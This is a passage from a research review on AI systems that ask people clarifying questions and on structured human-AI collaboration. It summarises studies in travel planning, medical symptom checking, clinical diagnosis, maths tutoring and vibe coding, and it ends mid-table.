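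It's less certain that the questions made people miss more faults. Someone can reject a faulty response because they dislike the hotel, without noticing that it's over budget. If the assistant has asked about hotels, the person no longer has that complaint and may accept the response, still without noticing the fault. On all the stricter measures, such as naming the fault or accepting the paragraph that contains it, people did worse when the assistant asked questions, but none of these differences was significant. Zheng and colleagues note that a larger study might detect them.

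The clearest evidence comes from comparing faults within the group that answered questions. The assistant asked about two of the three parts of each decision, and the fault could be in any of the three. People accepted 60% of responses unchanged when the fault was in a part the assistant had asked about, compared with 43% when it was in the third part. They also named the fault less often when the assistant had asked about that part (23% against 37%). Both differences were significant, but the difference in how often people later reported noticing the fault (37% against 43%) was not.

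People who hadn't been asked anything named the fault 38% of the time, almost the same as the 37% for faults in the part the assistant hadn't asked about. This suggests any loss of scrutiny was mainly in what the questions covered. Zheng and colleagues think people may treat a matter as settled once they have answered a question about it and seen their answer in the response. In the lock example, the assistant has settled who will install the lock but not whether it will arrive in time.

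The design can't show whether this explanation is correct. Paragraphs on topics the assistant had asked about also followed the person's stated preference, while the other paragraphs followed a preference picked at random. People may have read the first kind less critically because they had answered a question or because the paragraph gave them what they wanted. Familiarity with the topic may also have made them read faster. Adding a group that wrote its preferences into the original request could separate these explanations, because that group would get a personalised answer without being asked anything.

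The experiment has other limits. Participants didn't have to live in the apartment or pay for the lock, and people who do might check more carefully. On the other hand, the faults were relatively easy to find. In a pilot study with 21 people, six found the broken requirement, but only one found a factual error that contradicted the assistant's sources.

Zheng and colleagues suggest that an assistant should show which requirements it has checked, and check its own work more thoroughly on matters it has asked about. It could also ask the person to compare the response with their requirements before they accept it. The experiment tested none of these remedies. Asking people to make that comparison is a form of cognitive forcing, so it may annoy them.

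### Hearing one's own answers back

Guided questioning may create a further risk when the person's answers are evidence rather than preferences. Suppose the photographer glimpses what might be stripes and already suspects a Savannah sparrow. The program asks about the chest, the photographer says it's striped, and the program recommends "Savannah sparrow". This can feel like a second opinion, but the program may be relying on the same glimpse. If the stripes were only shadows, both are wrong for the same reason.

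Correlation neglect means treating overlapping evidence as independent. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) work out when this makes AI advice harmful in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*. In their model, a person estimates an unknown quantity from background knowledge, their own information and an AI's estimate. Each source has a precision, which is higher the more informative the source is, written $\tau_0$ for background knowledge, $\tau_H$ for the person's information and $\tau_A$ for the AI's. The overlap, $\lambda$, is the share of the AI's information that the person already has.

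The person understands how good each source is but ignores the overlap, and so counts the shared evidence twice. Their average squared error is

$$\frac{1}{T}\left(1 + \frac{2\lambda\tau_A}{T}\right)$$

where $T$ is the sum of the three precisions.

The fraction $1/T$ is the error the person would make if the sources really were independent. The part in brackets increases that error when the sources overlap, and equals 1 when $\lambda$ is 0. Without the AI, the person's error would be $1/(\tau_0 + \tau_H)$.

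Comparing the two errors shows when the advice helps. If less than half of the AI's information overlaps with the person's, the advice always reduces the error, even though the person misuses it. If more than half overlaps, it helps only when the AI is good enough to satisfy

$$\tau_A > (\tau_0 + \tau_H)(2\lambda - 1)$$

A weaker AI makes the person's estimate worse. This would never happen if the person allowed for the overlap correctly, because they could ignore the part they already knew.

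To apply this to guided questioning, suppose background knowledge and the person's information each have a precision of 1, so the error without advice is 0.50. The person then tells the AI everything they know about the case.

| What the AI's advice is based on | Overlap | Error if person ignores overlap | Error if person allows for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the person's answers | 100% | 0.56 | 0.50 |
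| The answers, plus half as much information of its own | 67% | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| As much information as the person has, none of it shared | 0% | 0.33 | 0.33 |

In the first row, the advice contains nothing new, yet it makes the person's estimate worse. It also makes them overconfident, because they believe their error is 0.33. Someone who ignores the overlap benefits from the advice only if the AI adds more than about a quarter as much information as the person gave it. In the second row, the AI alone would have an error of 0.40, so the person would do better to adopt its estimate than to combine it with their own.

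This application to question-asking systems is an inference. Amin and colleagues model shared information in general, but not an AI asking for it. Zheng and colleagues' participants stated preferences and overlooked requirements, which is different from counting the same evidence twice. The quiz study shows that people put great weight on an AI's agreement, but its AI systems answered without using the players' guesses.

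The risk also depends on what the person already knows. A beginner may see the stripes without knowing which sparrow they indicate. They can learn that from the program's recommendation, though not whether the bird actually has stripes. An expert who has already identified the species from the stripes learns less when the program agrees, so treating that agreement as confirmation is riskier for them.

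Amin and colleagues suggest training people to allow for overlap, or designing displays that separate new information from what the person already has. MYCIN's HOW command did part of this in the 1970s by tracing a conclusion back to the user's answer. A bird program could report, without being asked, that the striped chest is the photographer's own observation and that the photograph alone leaves the two species about equally likely.

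## Guided questioning against unguided use in health

The most direct comparison of guided questioning with unguided use comes from health. Someone with a stomach ache is in much the same position as the photographer with the sparrow. They can describe where it hurts and when it started, but may not know which details matter. Doctors deal with this by taking a history. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that history-taking alone provides the basis for 75 to 80% of diagnoses.

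### Capable models, little help

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when people decide for themselves what to tell a chatbot. Between August and October 2024, they recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each up to two of ten written medical scenarios to act out. In one, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to choose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, and four others had listed the conditions that could explain it.

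The researchers randomly assigned each person to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each of the four groups produced 600 responses.

Working on their own from the full scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition 95% of the time on average and chose the right course of action 56% of the time.

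| Model | Named a relevant condition, given the full scenario | Named one while talking to a person | Right course of action, given the full scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

People using the models did much worse. They named a relevant condition in no more than 34.5% of their final answers. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times higher, which implies a rate of at most about 48%. People using a model chose the right course of action no more than 44.2% of the time, not significantly more or less often than the control group. Guessing would have been right 20% of the time. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

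The models in this experiment are now old, and newer ones have more medical knowledge. But the older models could usually name a relevant condition when given all the facts, so lack of knowledge wasn't the main problem.

### Where the information got lost

The middle column of the table helps show where the failure occurred. On average, the models named a relevant condition 95% of the time when given the full scenario and 69% of the time in conversation, while people named one in under 35% of their answers. The rate therefore fell by about 26 percentage points between the full scenario and the conversation, and by at least 34 more between the models' suggestions and people's answers.

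Better questions could prevent the first loss. Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario, and found that 16 people left out important information in their first message. Seven of them mentioned more symptoms later, either unprompted or because the model asked, but the other nine never did. One person with the gallstones scenario didn't tell Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

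Two participants given a different scenario, a bleed around the brain, both told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One got advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Bean and colleagues use this pair to show how inconsistently models respond to similar messages, but only the person who got the right advice had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly. Sudden onset is a classic warning sign of such a bleed, and a doctor would have asked about it.

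Bad suggestions had other causes besides missing information. Some people limited the answers they got by asking narrow questions, such as whether stress could explain their symptoms. In two transcripts, the model's response focused on an incidental term, such as "Saudi Arabia".

The second loss happened when people chose among the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. People listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 39% were correct, so they did barely better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. Asking more about the symptoms wouldn't necessarily help people choose better.

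Bean and colleagues also repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than real people. Their scores on individual scenarios were unrelated to how well real people named conditions. Many methods for training assistants to ask questions have been tested only on simulated users, so these results are a reason to doubt how well those methods would work with real patients.

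Doctors interview patients because patients may not know which symptoms are important, and Bean and colleagues argue that AI systems for the public will need the same skill. Their experiment had no group in which the model led the interview, so it couldn't test this.

### Five versions of one symptom checker

Breda and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, compared five versions of SymptomAI, a chatbot that ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash. From June 2025 to April 2026, people in the United States could use the Fitbit app to describe their own symptoms to it. Each of the 13,917 people who completed at least one conversation used one version, chosen at random.

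| Version | What the chatbot's instructions required |
|---|---|
| User-led | Respond as normal, keep to health, and list possible conditions |
| Fixed standard questions | Ask a set list of questions that doctors use to take a history |
| Flexible standard questions | Cover the same topics in its own words and skip what doesn't apply |
| Free questions, running list | Choose its own questions and show its five best guesses at every turn |
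| Free questions, final list | Choose its own questions and show its five best guesses only at the end |

The last four versions could ask at most two questions at a time, and a conversation was supposed to last about six turns. The standard questions covered where the symptoms were, when they started, how severe they were, and what made them better or worse. They also covered other illnesses, risk factors and the effect on daily life.

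The user-led version could also ask questions, but it didn't have to, and it could answer whenever it had none left. The trial therefore compares required questioning with optional questioning, which is reasonably close to the choice a developer faces.

In one published conversation where the method worked well, a person reported an urgent need to urinate, pain and bloating in the lower abdomen, and cloudy urine. Over four rounds, the chatbot asked when this had started, how bad the pain was, whether anything helped, and whether there was fever or any relevant history. It then listed a urinary tract infection first, which matched the diagnosis the person reported.

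In a conversation that a clinician rated as poor, the person typed only "Fatigue". The chatbot replied with several questions at once, about duration, severity and other symptoms. The person answered "Headache", and the chatbot asked another set of questions about the headache. It ended with general advice about tiredness that listed thyroid disorders among many possible causes. The person's reported diagnosis was Hashimoto's disease, a thyroid condition. The chatbot did ask questions, but asking several at once made it easy to answer one and ignore the rest.

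To score the versions, Breda and colleagues asked participants, at the end of the conversation or two weeks later, to report any diagnosis they had received from a healthcare provider. By the end of the study, 1,228 people had given a usable answer. Three family doctors judged the 517 cases available when the evaluation began.

For each case, two of the doctors read the conversation with the chatbot's diagnoses removed, and each listed five possible diagnoses. The third doctor ranked these two lists and the chatbot's without knowing who had written them, then saw the reported diagnosis and checked which lists contained it. Top-5 accuracy is the share of lists that contain the right diagnosis among five candidates.

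The two versions with standard questions had a combined top-5 accuracy of 75.6%, and the two that chose their own questions had 71.4%. The difference was not significant (p = 0.155). Gemini seems to have chosen questions about as well as a medical-school checklist would, although the result is also compatible with the checklist being up to about ten points better.

All four versions did significantly better than the user-led one (p < 0.001), averaging about 73.5%. Breda and colleagues put the average gain at about 27% but don't specify whether this is relative or in percentage points. The user-led version would have scored about 46% if the gain is in percentage points, or about 58% if it is relative.

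Percentage points seem more likely, because if the 517 cases were spread evenly over the five versions, the gap between 58% and 73.5% would probably be too small to reach p < 0.001, while the gap between 46% and 73.5% would reach it easily. The actual number of cases behind each comparison may have been different.

The doctors also ranked the chatbot's list first in 53.3% of cases, according to *SymptomAI*, Breda and Sunshine's (2026) summary for Google Research. Chance would be 33%. The chatbot's lists also contained the reported diagnosis more often than the doctors' lists did. But the doctors could only read someone else's interview and couldn't ask their own questions, which is a serious handicap in a comparison about the value of asking.

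### How much of the gain came from asking

Besides differing in its questions, the user-led version had instructions that asked for a list of diagnoses without giving a number, while the instructions for the other four versions required five. A shorter list has fewer chances to include the right answer. Some user-led conversations had no list, and Breda and colleagues generated lists for them afterwards in a supplementary analysis. Part of the 27% may come from asking the chatbot for five answers. Requiring five in the user-led version too would have made the comparison cleaner.

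About 40,000 people enrolled in the trial and 13,917 completed a conversation, but the doctors judged only 517 of these, under 4%. Random assignment made the five groups similar at the start, but dropout could have made them differ by the end. If being asked many questions drove away impatient people, those who stayed may have been unusually good at describing their symptoms, which would make the versions that asked questions look better than they are.

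Another step probably had the opposite effect. Breda and colleagues removed conversations in which the person typed fewer than ten words or which Gemini rated as impossible to assess. These poor conversations were probably more common when the chatbot didn't have to ask for details, so removing them would make the user-led version look better than it was.

Breda and colleagues compared people who reported a diagnosis with the other participants and found only small differences in age, gender, weight and type of illness. This is some evidence that the results apply to other Fitbit users, but it doesn't show that the people judged were similar across the five groups.

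The reported diagnoses were uncertain. Participants may have misunderstood their doctor or reported an old diagnosis, and Breda and colleagues cite an estimate that 10 to 15% of clinical encounters involve a diagnostic error. If these mistakes were equally common in all five groups, they would mostly make the versions look more alike than they were. The study doesn't rule out a more worrying possibility, that the chatbot influenced the diagnosis. Some participants went to a doctor after seeing the chatbot's list, and might have mentioned it during the appointment.

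Gemini 2.0 Flash is an old model. When Breda and colleagues had later Gemini models read the same conversations and write new lists, accuracy improved only slightly. This suggests that better reasoning couldn't make up for what the conversations lacked, though errors in the reported diagnoses would also limit the score. A current model might ask better questions, or ask them without instructions, which would shrink the advantage of forcing it to ask. The old transcripts can't be used to test this, because different questions would have changed the conversations.

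Google also designed, ran and analysed the trial of its own system. The doctors ranked the lists without knowing which came from the chatbot, which guards against bias in the rankings but not in choices such as how to word the user-led instructions. Google also makes the general-purpose chatbot that the user-led version imitated, though, so its commercial interest in the result is less one-sided than usual. Breda and colleagues are releasing the conversations and the doctors' judgements, with identifying details removed, to qualified researchers, who could check the effect of list length.

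Only 31% of the trial's participants were men, and all were Fitbit users. To see whether the system was as accurate for other people, Breda and colleagues also recruited people from a general survey panel, 1,509 of whom had a usable diagnosis. An AI scorer found the right diagnosis in 77.7% of the lists for this group and 72.6% of those for the Fitbit users. But the panel members had filled in a questionnaire, which the researchers reformatted as a chat. The comparison therefore suggests that the system can work from a detailed history, but it doesn't test whether the live questions helped to obtain one.

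The direction of the result is believable because it fits the omissions that Bean and colleagues found in their transcripts, and because the advantage appeared with both standard and free questions. The size of the benefit is much less certain.

Asking is also not enough by itself. Breda and colleagues cite a 2015 review of 23 older online symptom checkers, which work from the symptoms people enter. The checkers listed the correct diagnosis first in only 34% of evaluations. They could collect information but were bad at interpreting it, whereas the chatbots in Bean and colleagues' experiment were better at interpreting information than at collecting it.

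### What people think of being asked

The SymptomAI version with free questions and a running list was a variant of an earlier Google prototype, Wayfinding AI. *Towards better health conversations* (Schaekermann and Sayres, 2025) describes four studies of Wayfinding AI with 163 people in total. The researchers first interviewed 33 people about looking for health information online. Many found it hard to put their concerns into words, and one described the process as "throw all the words in there" and see what comes back.

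Most of these people preferred a chatbot that asked questions first over one that gave a full answer at once. They found it more personal and reassuring, and closer to talking to a doctor. But they engaged less when the questions were irrelevant, badly worded or buried in long paragraphs.

The researchers designed Wayfinding AI to avoid these problems. It asks up to three questions per turn and gives the best answer it can from what the person has shared so far. It then explains how each new reply has changed that answer. The questions appear in the left column and the answer in the right, so a long answer can't hide the questions.

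The randomised part of the research involved 130 people in the United States who had a health question of their own. They used both Wayfinding AI and an ordinary version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, in random order, for at least three minutes each. They then rated the two systems and chose between them.

People preferred Wayfinding AI for its helpfulness, its relevance, how well it understood their goal, and how well it tailored the conversation to them. The researchers also asked about ease of use and efficiency, but Schaekermann and Sayres don't report a preference for Wayfinding AI on either. The prototype differed from ordinary Gemini in its layout and explanations as well as its questions, so the study can't show how much each contributed to these preferences.

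The study did not measure whether people ended up with correct information. Satisfaction is a weak substitute, especially because Zheng and colleagues found that people who had answered questions were more satisfied with an assistant's advice but checked it less. The SymptomAI trial partly addresses this limitation by testing the accuracy of a similar design.

### What the questions cost

Questions also take time. When people were trying to find the cause of their symptoms, conversations with Wayfinding AI averaged 4.96 turns, compared with 3.29 for ordinary Gemini. The extra turns are worthwhile for someone who would otherwise miss a serious illness, but not for someone who only wants to know whether a cold usually lasts a week. Everyone in the study had agreed to spend at least three minutes with each system, so it can't show how many people would give up if they could leave at any time.

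In an emergency, the delay caused by questioning could do harm. The instructions for SymptomAI's standard-question versions placed the advice to seek urgent care at the end of the interview, after the list of diagnoses. A chatbot that followed them literally could ask someone with crushing chest pain about their family history before telling them to call an ambulance. A running list reduces this risk because the person sees the possibilities from the first turn. Checking for emergencies first, and ending the questions at any warning sign, would be safer still. Horvitz described the same trade-off between asking and acting for LookOut, though the stakes were much lower there because a mistake might mean a wrongly booked meeting.

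### Interviews in the clinic

A chatbot can also interview a patient for a doctor, who then makes the diagnosis. Breithaupt, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Designing and Evaluating a Conversational Agent for Early Diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease*, built a voice system for people with suspected dementia. Doctors need to take a long history from these patients, often with help from a spouse or an adult child. A specialist clinic may spend one or two hours on it, while an ordinary primary care visit in the United States lasts 20 minutes or less.

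The system ran on Claude 3.5 and covered about 30 topics, including memory, language, personality and movement. Each topic had a main question and three or four follow-ups that depended on the reply. For instance, if a person reported memory problems, the system asked for an example, then asked about misplaced items, repeated questions, how long the problem had lasted, and whether it made daily tasks harder. It waited through five seconds of silence before speaking, or ten after questions that needed a longer answer, because patients often paused while trying to remember.

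At first, most questions needed only a yes or no, and the first five participants gave very short answers. The researchers rewrote the script to begin with open questions and left those five out of the analysis. Yes-or-no questions had worked well when GPT-4 interviewed people about their preferences, but those people knew what they liked, whereas someone with memory loss may not recognise a symptom until they start describing their week.

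Thirty patients then used the revised system, and some of them also had an interview with a dementia specialist who didn't know the system's findings. The symptoms from the two kinds of interview showed promising agreement, and the system left fewer symptoms undiscussed than the clinicians did. A program that works through 30 topics in order will skip less than a specialist who follows the most promising lead. But a specialist may skip a topic out of good judgement, so fuller coverage doesn't necessarily make a better interview.

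Patients appreciated the system's patience and thoroughness. But the study compared one interviewer with another, so it can't show whether guided questions work better than letting patients tell their own story. Breithaupt and colleagues also did not test whether the transcripts led to better diagnoses, and they call for larger studies before anyone deploys the system.

Google tested a similar idea with AMIE, a medical chatbot that took histories from 98 real patients at one hospital. *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026) announced the results in October. *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (Live Well News, 2026) reports that physicians watched every conversation and never had to stop one for the safety reasons they had set in advance. They did correct or add to as many as six of the chats.

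These results are encouraging about safety under supervision, but with only 98 patients, the true rate of stops could be as high as about 3% even though none occurred. The study, which Google's parent company funded, also had no comparison group, so it can't establish that AMIE's questions produced better histories, care or relationships than patients would have had anyway.

### A right list and a right decision

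In the SymptomAI study, Breda and colleagues counted a case as correct when the chatbot's list contained the diagnosis, whether or not the person believed it, understood it or acted on it. Bean and colleagues instead scored the conclusions people reached themselves. A system can therefore do very well on the first measure without improving people's results on the second.

A simple formula connects the two. Let $m$ be the share of conversations in which the system names a right condition, $a$ the share of those in which the person adopts it, and $b$ the share of the remaining conversations in which the person gets it right anyway. The share of people who end up right is

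$$P = ma + (1-m)b$$

Guided questioning mainly raises $m$. In Bean and colleagues' experiment, $m$ was about 0.69 and $P$ was at most 0.345, so $a$, the rate at which people adopted a correct suggestion, was at most about 0.50.

Suppose perfect questioning had given the models every relevant fact, raising $m$ to 0.95, while people still chose among the suggestions as before. At most about 48% of people would then have named a relevant condition, up from 34.5%. That would only be about as good as the control group, most of whom used search engines and familiar websites.

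This estimate assumes that questioning doesn't change $a$, but it might. A person who has answered questions about their symptoms may find the resulting advice more convincing, and a system with better information may offer fewer wrong alternatives. Both effects would raise $a$, though a person who accepts advice more readily benefits only when the advice is right.

In SymptomAI's AI-scored set of 1,228 cases, the chatbot's five suggestions included the right diagnosis 73% of the time, but the first suggestion was right only 43% of the time. Someone who believed the first suggestion would often be wrong, and anyone who read all five would have to choose among them without medical training.

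The diagnosis may also matter less than what the person does next. Someone who correctly suspects a serious condition may still come to great harm by staying at home. In Bean and colleagues' experiment, the models chose the right course of action only 56% of the time even when given the full scenario, so better questions alone would not have fixed their advice. Breda and colleagues did not score what participants decided to do.

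*Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment* (Xi, 2026) summarises a study by Cotte and colleagues that came closer to measuring decisions. Cotte and colleagues looked at how people's plans for seeking care changed after using an AI symptom-assessment platform, and at the care those people actually received. The assessment reduced uncertainty and led to more appropriate use of healthcare. This is the right kind of outcome to measure, but a change after using one platform can't show whether an ordinary chatbot would have helped as much.

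None of these studies randomly assigned people to a guided or an unguided system and then scored the decisions those people made. Bean and colleagues' scenarios would suit such a trial because doctors have already agreed on the right course of action for each. Researchers could give one group a current model with SymptomAI's standard questions and another group the same model without them, require the same number of suggestions from both, and record how long each conversation took. People acting out a scenario don't feel pain or fear, so a good result would still need to be confirmed with real patients, as Bean and colleagues recommend.

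## Structured teamwork in clinics, classrooms and software work

Access to a chatbot barely helped doctors in an early trial, even though they know which symptoms matter and so should be better than patients at giving a chatbot the relevant information. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases adapted from real patients. Half could use GPT-4 however they liked, along with their usual reference sites and search engines. The control group had only the usual sources.

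The doctors led the exchange, and the chatbot responded to what they typed. Graders scored each case on the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, the final diagnosis and the next steps. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, not a significant difference. GPT-4 alone scored 92% when the researchers gave it each full case with a prompt they had refined.

Goh and colleagues suggest that doctors may need training in writing prompts, or that hospitals could build ready-made prompts into their software. The chatbot could also point out findings that don't fit the doctor's diagnosis. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review, points out that the trial tested none of the explanations for its result. The trial's margin of error also doesn't rule out a modest benefit.

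Doctor-led use did better in another trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*. It randomly assigned 92 doctors to use either GPT-4 plus the usual sources or the usual sources alone on five cases about managing a patient's care. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher and spent about two minutes longer on each case, according to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*. The two trials' results may differ because of the tasks, the scoring or how the doctors used the chatbot.

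### A fixed order for doctor and AI

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, used Goh and colleagues' cases and scoring to test a more structured exchange. They instructed GPT-4 to analyse each case separately from the clinician and then compare the two analyses. The system produced a table of agreements and disagreements, with a short critique of each diagnosis, and invited the clinician to discuss it.

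The researchers randomly assigned 70 clinicians to one of two orders. With the AI first, the clinician pasted in the case and saw the AI's diagnoses and suggested next steps before answering. With the AI second, the clinician answered alone using the usual sources, then pasted in the case and their answers. After seeing the AI's response, they had to keep or revise their answers.

Average scores were 85% when the AI came first, 82% when it came second, and 75% with the usual sources alone. The difference between the two orders was not significant. The AI averaged 87% by itself, so the trial found no evidence that people working with the AI do better than the AI alone.

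The 75% is the score for the answers that clinicians in the AI-second group gave before they saw the AI's analysis, not the score of a separate control group. Comparing it with 82% shows how much the same clinicians improved after reading that analysis and reconsidering the case. The comparison can't show a gain over unguided use, because nobody in the trial used an ordinary chatbot. Doing so might have raised scores just as much.

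To fill this gap, Everett and colleagues compare their results with Goh and colleagues' trial, where doctors without AI had scored about the same. They conclude that the improvement came from tailoring GPT-4 for collaboration. But the trials took place a year apart with different participants, 39% of whom used generative AI at least weekly in the later trial, compared with 16% in the earlier one. A facilitator also showed the later group how to paste in the whole case. GPT-4 already did well on full cases, so this alone could explain much of the gain.

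Every case already included the patient's history, examination and test results, so the system did not need to ask for facts. The trial therefore tested a structured workflow rather than questioning.

The order of answering seems to have affected the AI as well as the clinicians. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the clinician went first, and 3% of the time when the AI did. The clinician's answers apparently influenced the AI even though it had instructions to ignore them. As in Amin and colleagues' model, this overlap makes the AI's agreement with the clinician weaker evidence.

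On the final diagnosis and next steps, the AI-first group scored 8.9 percentage points higher than the AI-second group, a significant difference. Within the AI-second group, seeing the AI's analysis improved these answers in 36% of cases and made them worse in 8%.

### Reminders about responsibility

A workflow can also specify who is accountable for the result. *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (Liu and Wu, 2026) tested how this affects diagnostic quality, using 96 doctors and ten cases adapted from the Chinese medical licensing exam. For each case, doctors gave a diagnosis and rated their confidence in it, then saw GPT-5.2's diagnosis and reasons. If the two diagnoses differed, the program asked whether the doctor wanted to revise theirs.

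All four groups followed this sequence. The control group had no special rule about responsibility. Another group read that the doctor was fully responsible, and a third read that the doctor and the AI's developers shared responsibility equally. In the "dynamic" group, the program reminded doctors about responsibility when they disagreed with the AI.

| Rule about responsibility | Final accuracy | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
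|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 59% | 15 points |
| Doctor fully responsible | 60% | 19 points |
| Equal responsibility | 50% | 38 points |
| Reminders at disagreement | 72% | 4 points |

Doctors who got the reminders did significantly better than the control group on both measures. Equal responsibility significantly widened the gap between confidence and accuracy, but the fall in accuracy was not significant (p = 0.07). These two groups started with similar accuracy and changed their diagnoses about equally often, so they seem to have differed mainly in which diagnoses they changed.

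Liu and Wu think that sharing responsibility may lead doctors to leave the checking to the AI, but they didn't measure how responsible the doctors felt. A gain of 12 points from a reminder is surprisingly large, and each group had only 24 doctors, so the study needs repeating. The reminders might also lose their effect once doctors have seen hundreds of them.

The reminder resembles cognitive forcing, but it doesn't gather information about the patient, so this trial didn't test clarifying questions either. The program also didn't address mistakes that the doctor and the AI shared, because it went straight to the next case when they agreed. Yet in Gor and colleagues' quiz, agreement with a wrong AI was especially misleading.

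### Tutors that wait and tutors that step in

A student can get the right answer with an AI's help and still learn nothing, so classroom trials need a test without the AI. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports such a trial with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school. In each of four sessions, a teacher reviewed a maths topic, the students practised, and then they took an exam on very similar problems without any help.

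During practice, the control group had their textbook and notes. Another group also had "GPT Base", an open chatbot much like ChatGPT. A third had "GPT Tutor", which ran on the same model, GPT-4, but gave hints and withheld the full solution. In both cases students started the conversation, but GPT Tutor was supposed to respond by asking to see their work and asking where they were stuck.

| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score without help |
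|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| Open chatbot | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| Tutor version | 64.5% | 31.7% |

Relative to the control group, practice scores were 48% higher with the open chatbot and 127% higher with the tutor. On the exam, students who had used the open chatbot scored 17% lower than the control group, while the tutor group scored about the same. The tutor's design therefore avoided the harm but produced no measurable gain in learning over a textbook. The scores for the two chatbot groups are the control group's average plus each chatbot's estimated effect.

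Students most often asked the open chatbot, "What is the answer?" It got the answer right only 51% of the time, and its errors lowered their practice scores. But its reasoning errors on a practice problem did not noticeably lower scores on the matching exam problem. Students who had learned the faulty method would probably have repeated it on the exam, so they seem to have copied the answers without learning the method.

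The tutor also had information that the open chatbot lacked. Its prompt, reproduced in the working paper *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, included the correct solution and teachers' notes on common mistakes. This information may account for much of the gain in practice scores, but the trial can't separate its effect from the effects of asking for the student's work and withholding the answer.

Students with the open chatbot didn't realize they had learned less, and those with the tutor overestimated how well they had done on the exam.

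An AI tutor that asks good questions can do little if students rarely start a conversation. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) report a two-year trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools. Randomly assigned students used the maths site Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, which the researchers had set to coach rather than give answers. The comparison group had other digital maths programs and small-group lessons with a teacher, according to the education news site Chalkbeat.

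Maths scores rose by about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, roughly what studies of Khan Academy without its AI tutor, Khanmigo, have found. The comparison tested the whole programme, so it can't isolate the effect of Khanmigo's questions. Students also had to ask for Khanmigo's help, and they engaged with it in only 17% of the sessions in which they made mistakes.

Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026), in *Turning Errors into Successes*, gave the initiative to the tutor. They recruited 400 adults who couldn't yet write an equation for the amount of fencing around a field, and gave each of them three practice problems. After each attempt, one group saw only the correct answer and another also saw a standard explanation. A third saw the standard explanation and, after a mistake, a short AI explanation of the error. In the last group, an AI tutor questioned people after each mistake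 until they found the answer or ran out of turns.

One problem involved 500 feet of fencing around a rectangular yard, with a 10-foot gate in a side of length $x$. A participant wrote $x + 2y = 500$. The tutor asked what the perimeter would be without a gate, then how the gate changed the amount of fencing. The participant replied that they had removed one $x$ because "we don't need that side". The reply revealed to the tutor that the participant thought the gate took up the whole side. The tutor asked whether it did, and the participant corrected the equation to $2x + 2y - 10 = 500$.

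People corrected 64% of their mistakes this way. On harder versions of the practised problems, they later scored 9 percentage points (0.24 standard deviations) higher than people who had read explanations (p = 0.048). They did no better on a kind of problem they hadn't practised or on one that combined several skills. Their sessions averaged 13.3 minutes, compared with about 7 for the other groups, yet they found the practice less frustrating.

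Of these classroom trials, this one comes closest to isolating the effect of questioning, because the same AI model supplied both the explanations and the questions. Asher and colleagues had predicted that questioning would not improve learning, so wishful analysis is less likely. But the questions came with extra attempts and almost twice as much time, and either could account for the gain. Students were tested immediately, so the trial doesn't show whether the benefit lasts. It compares questions with explanations, but no group had an open chatbot, so it can't show whether guided use is better than unguided use.

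Larger gains have come from trials that provide less evidence about questioning. In the trial reported in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026), instructors designed AI tools for their own courses, which enrolled 7,200 students in total. Control classes got their tools a term later. Exam scores rose by 0.32 standard deviations when analysed by student and 0.26 when analysed by class. Instructors in 19 classes built coaches that used Socratic questions to lead students towards an answer. Others built simulations, practice tests and guides to the course material, and the trial was too small to show which tools helped.

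In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), Google's LearnLM team and the maths platform Eedi compared an AI tutor with human tutors for 165 British pupils. Pupils who had used the AI solved 66.2% of new problems on later topics, compared with 60.7% for those who had only human tutors. The tutors praised the AI's Socratic questions, but human tutors could ask questions too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the questions.

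### When the AI sets the direction

Initiative can also mean telling others what to do next, which AI systems have sometimes done badly. In vibe coding, a person describes the result they want in ordinary language and an AI writes the code. Hu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) ran 20 experiments with 737 people in *Why Human Guidance Matters in Collaborative Vibe Coding*.

The task was to reproduce a picture of an animal, such as a cat or a giraffe, using code that draws shapes. GPT-5 wrote all the code. In each round, a "selector" chose between the latest drawing and the previous one, and an "instructor" looked at the chosen drawing and the target picture and said what to change. People did both jobs in some chains of 15 rounds, and GPT-5 did both in others. Separate groups of people rated how closely the drawings matched the targets.

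The human-led and AI-led drawings were about equally good after the first round. The human-led ones then improved by 23%, while the AI-led ones got worse. Further experiments split the two jobs between people and AI:

| Who gave instructions | Who chose the better drawing | Average rating, last three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Person | AI | 2.88 |
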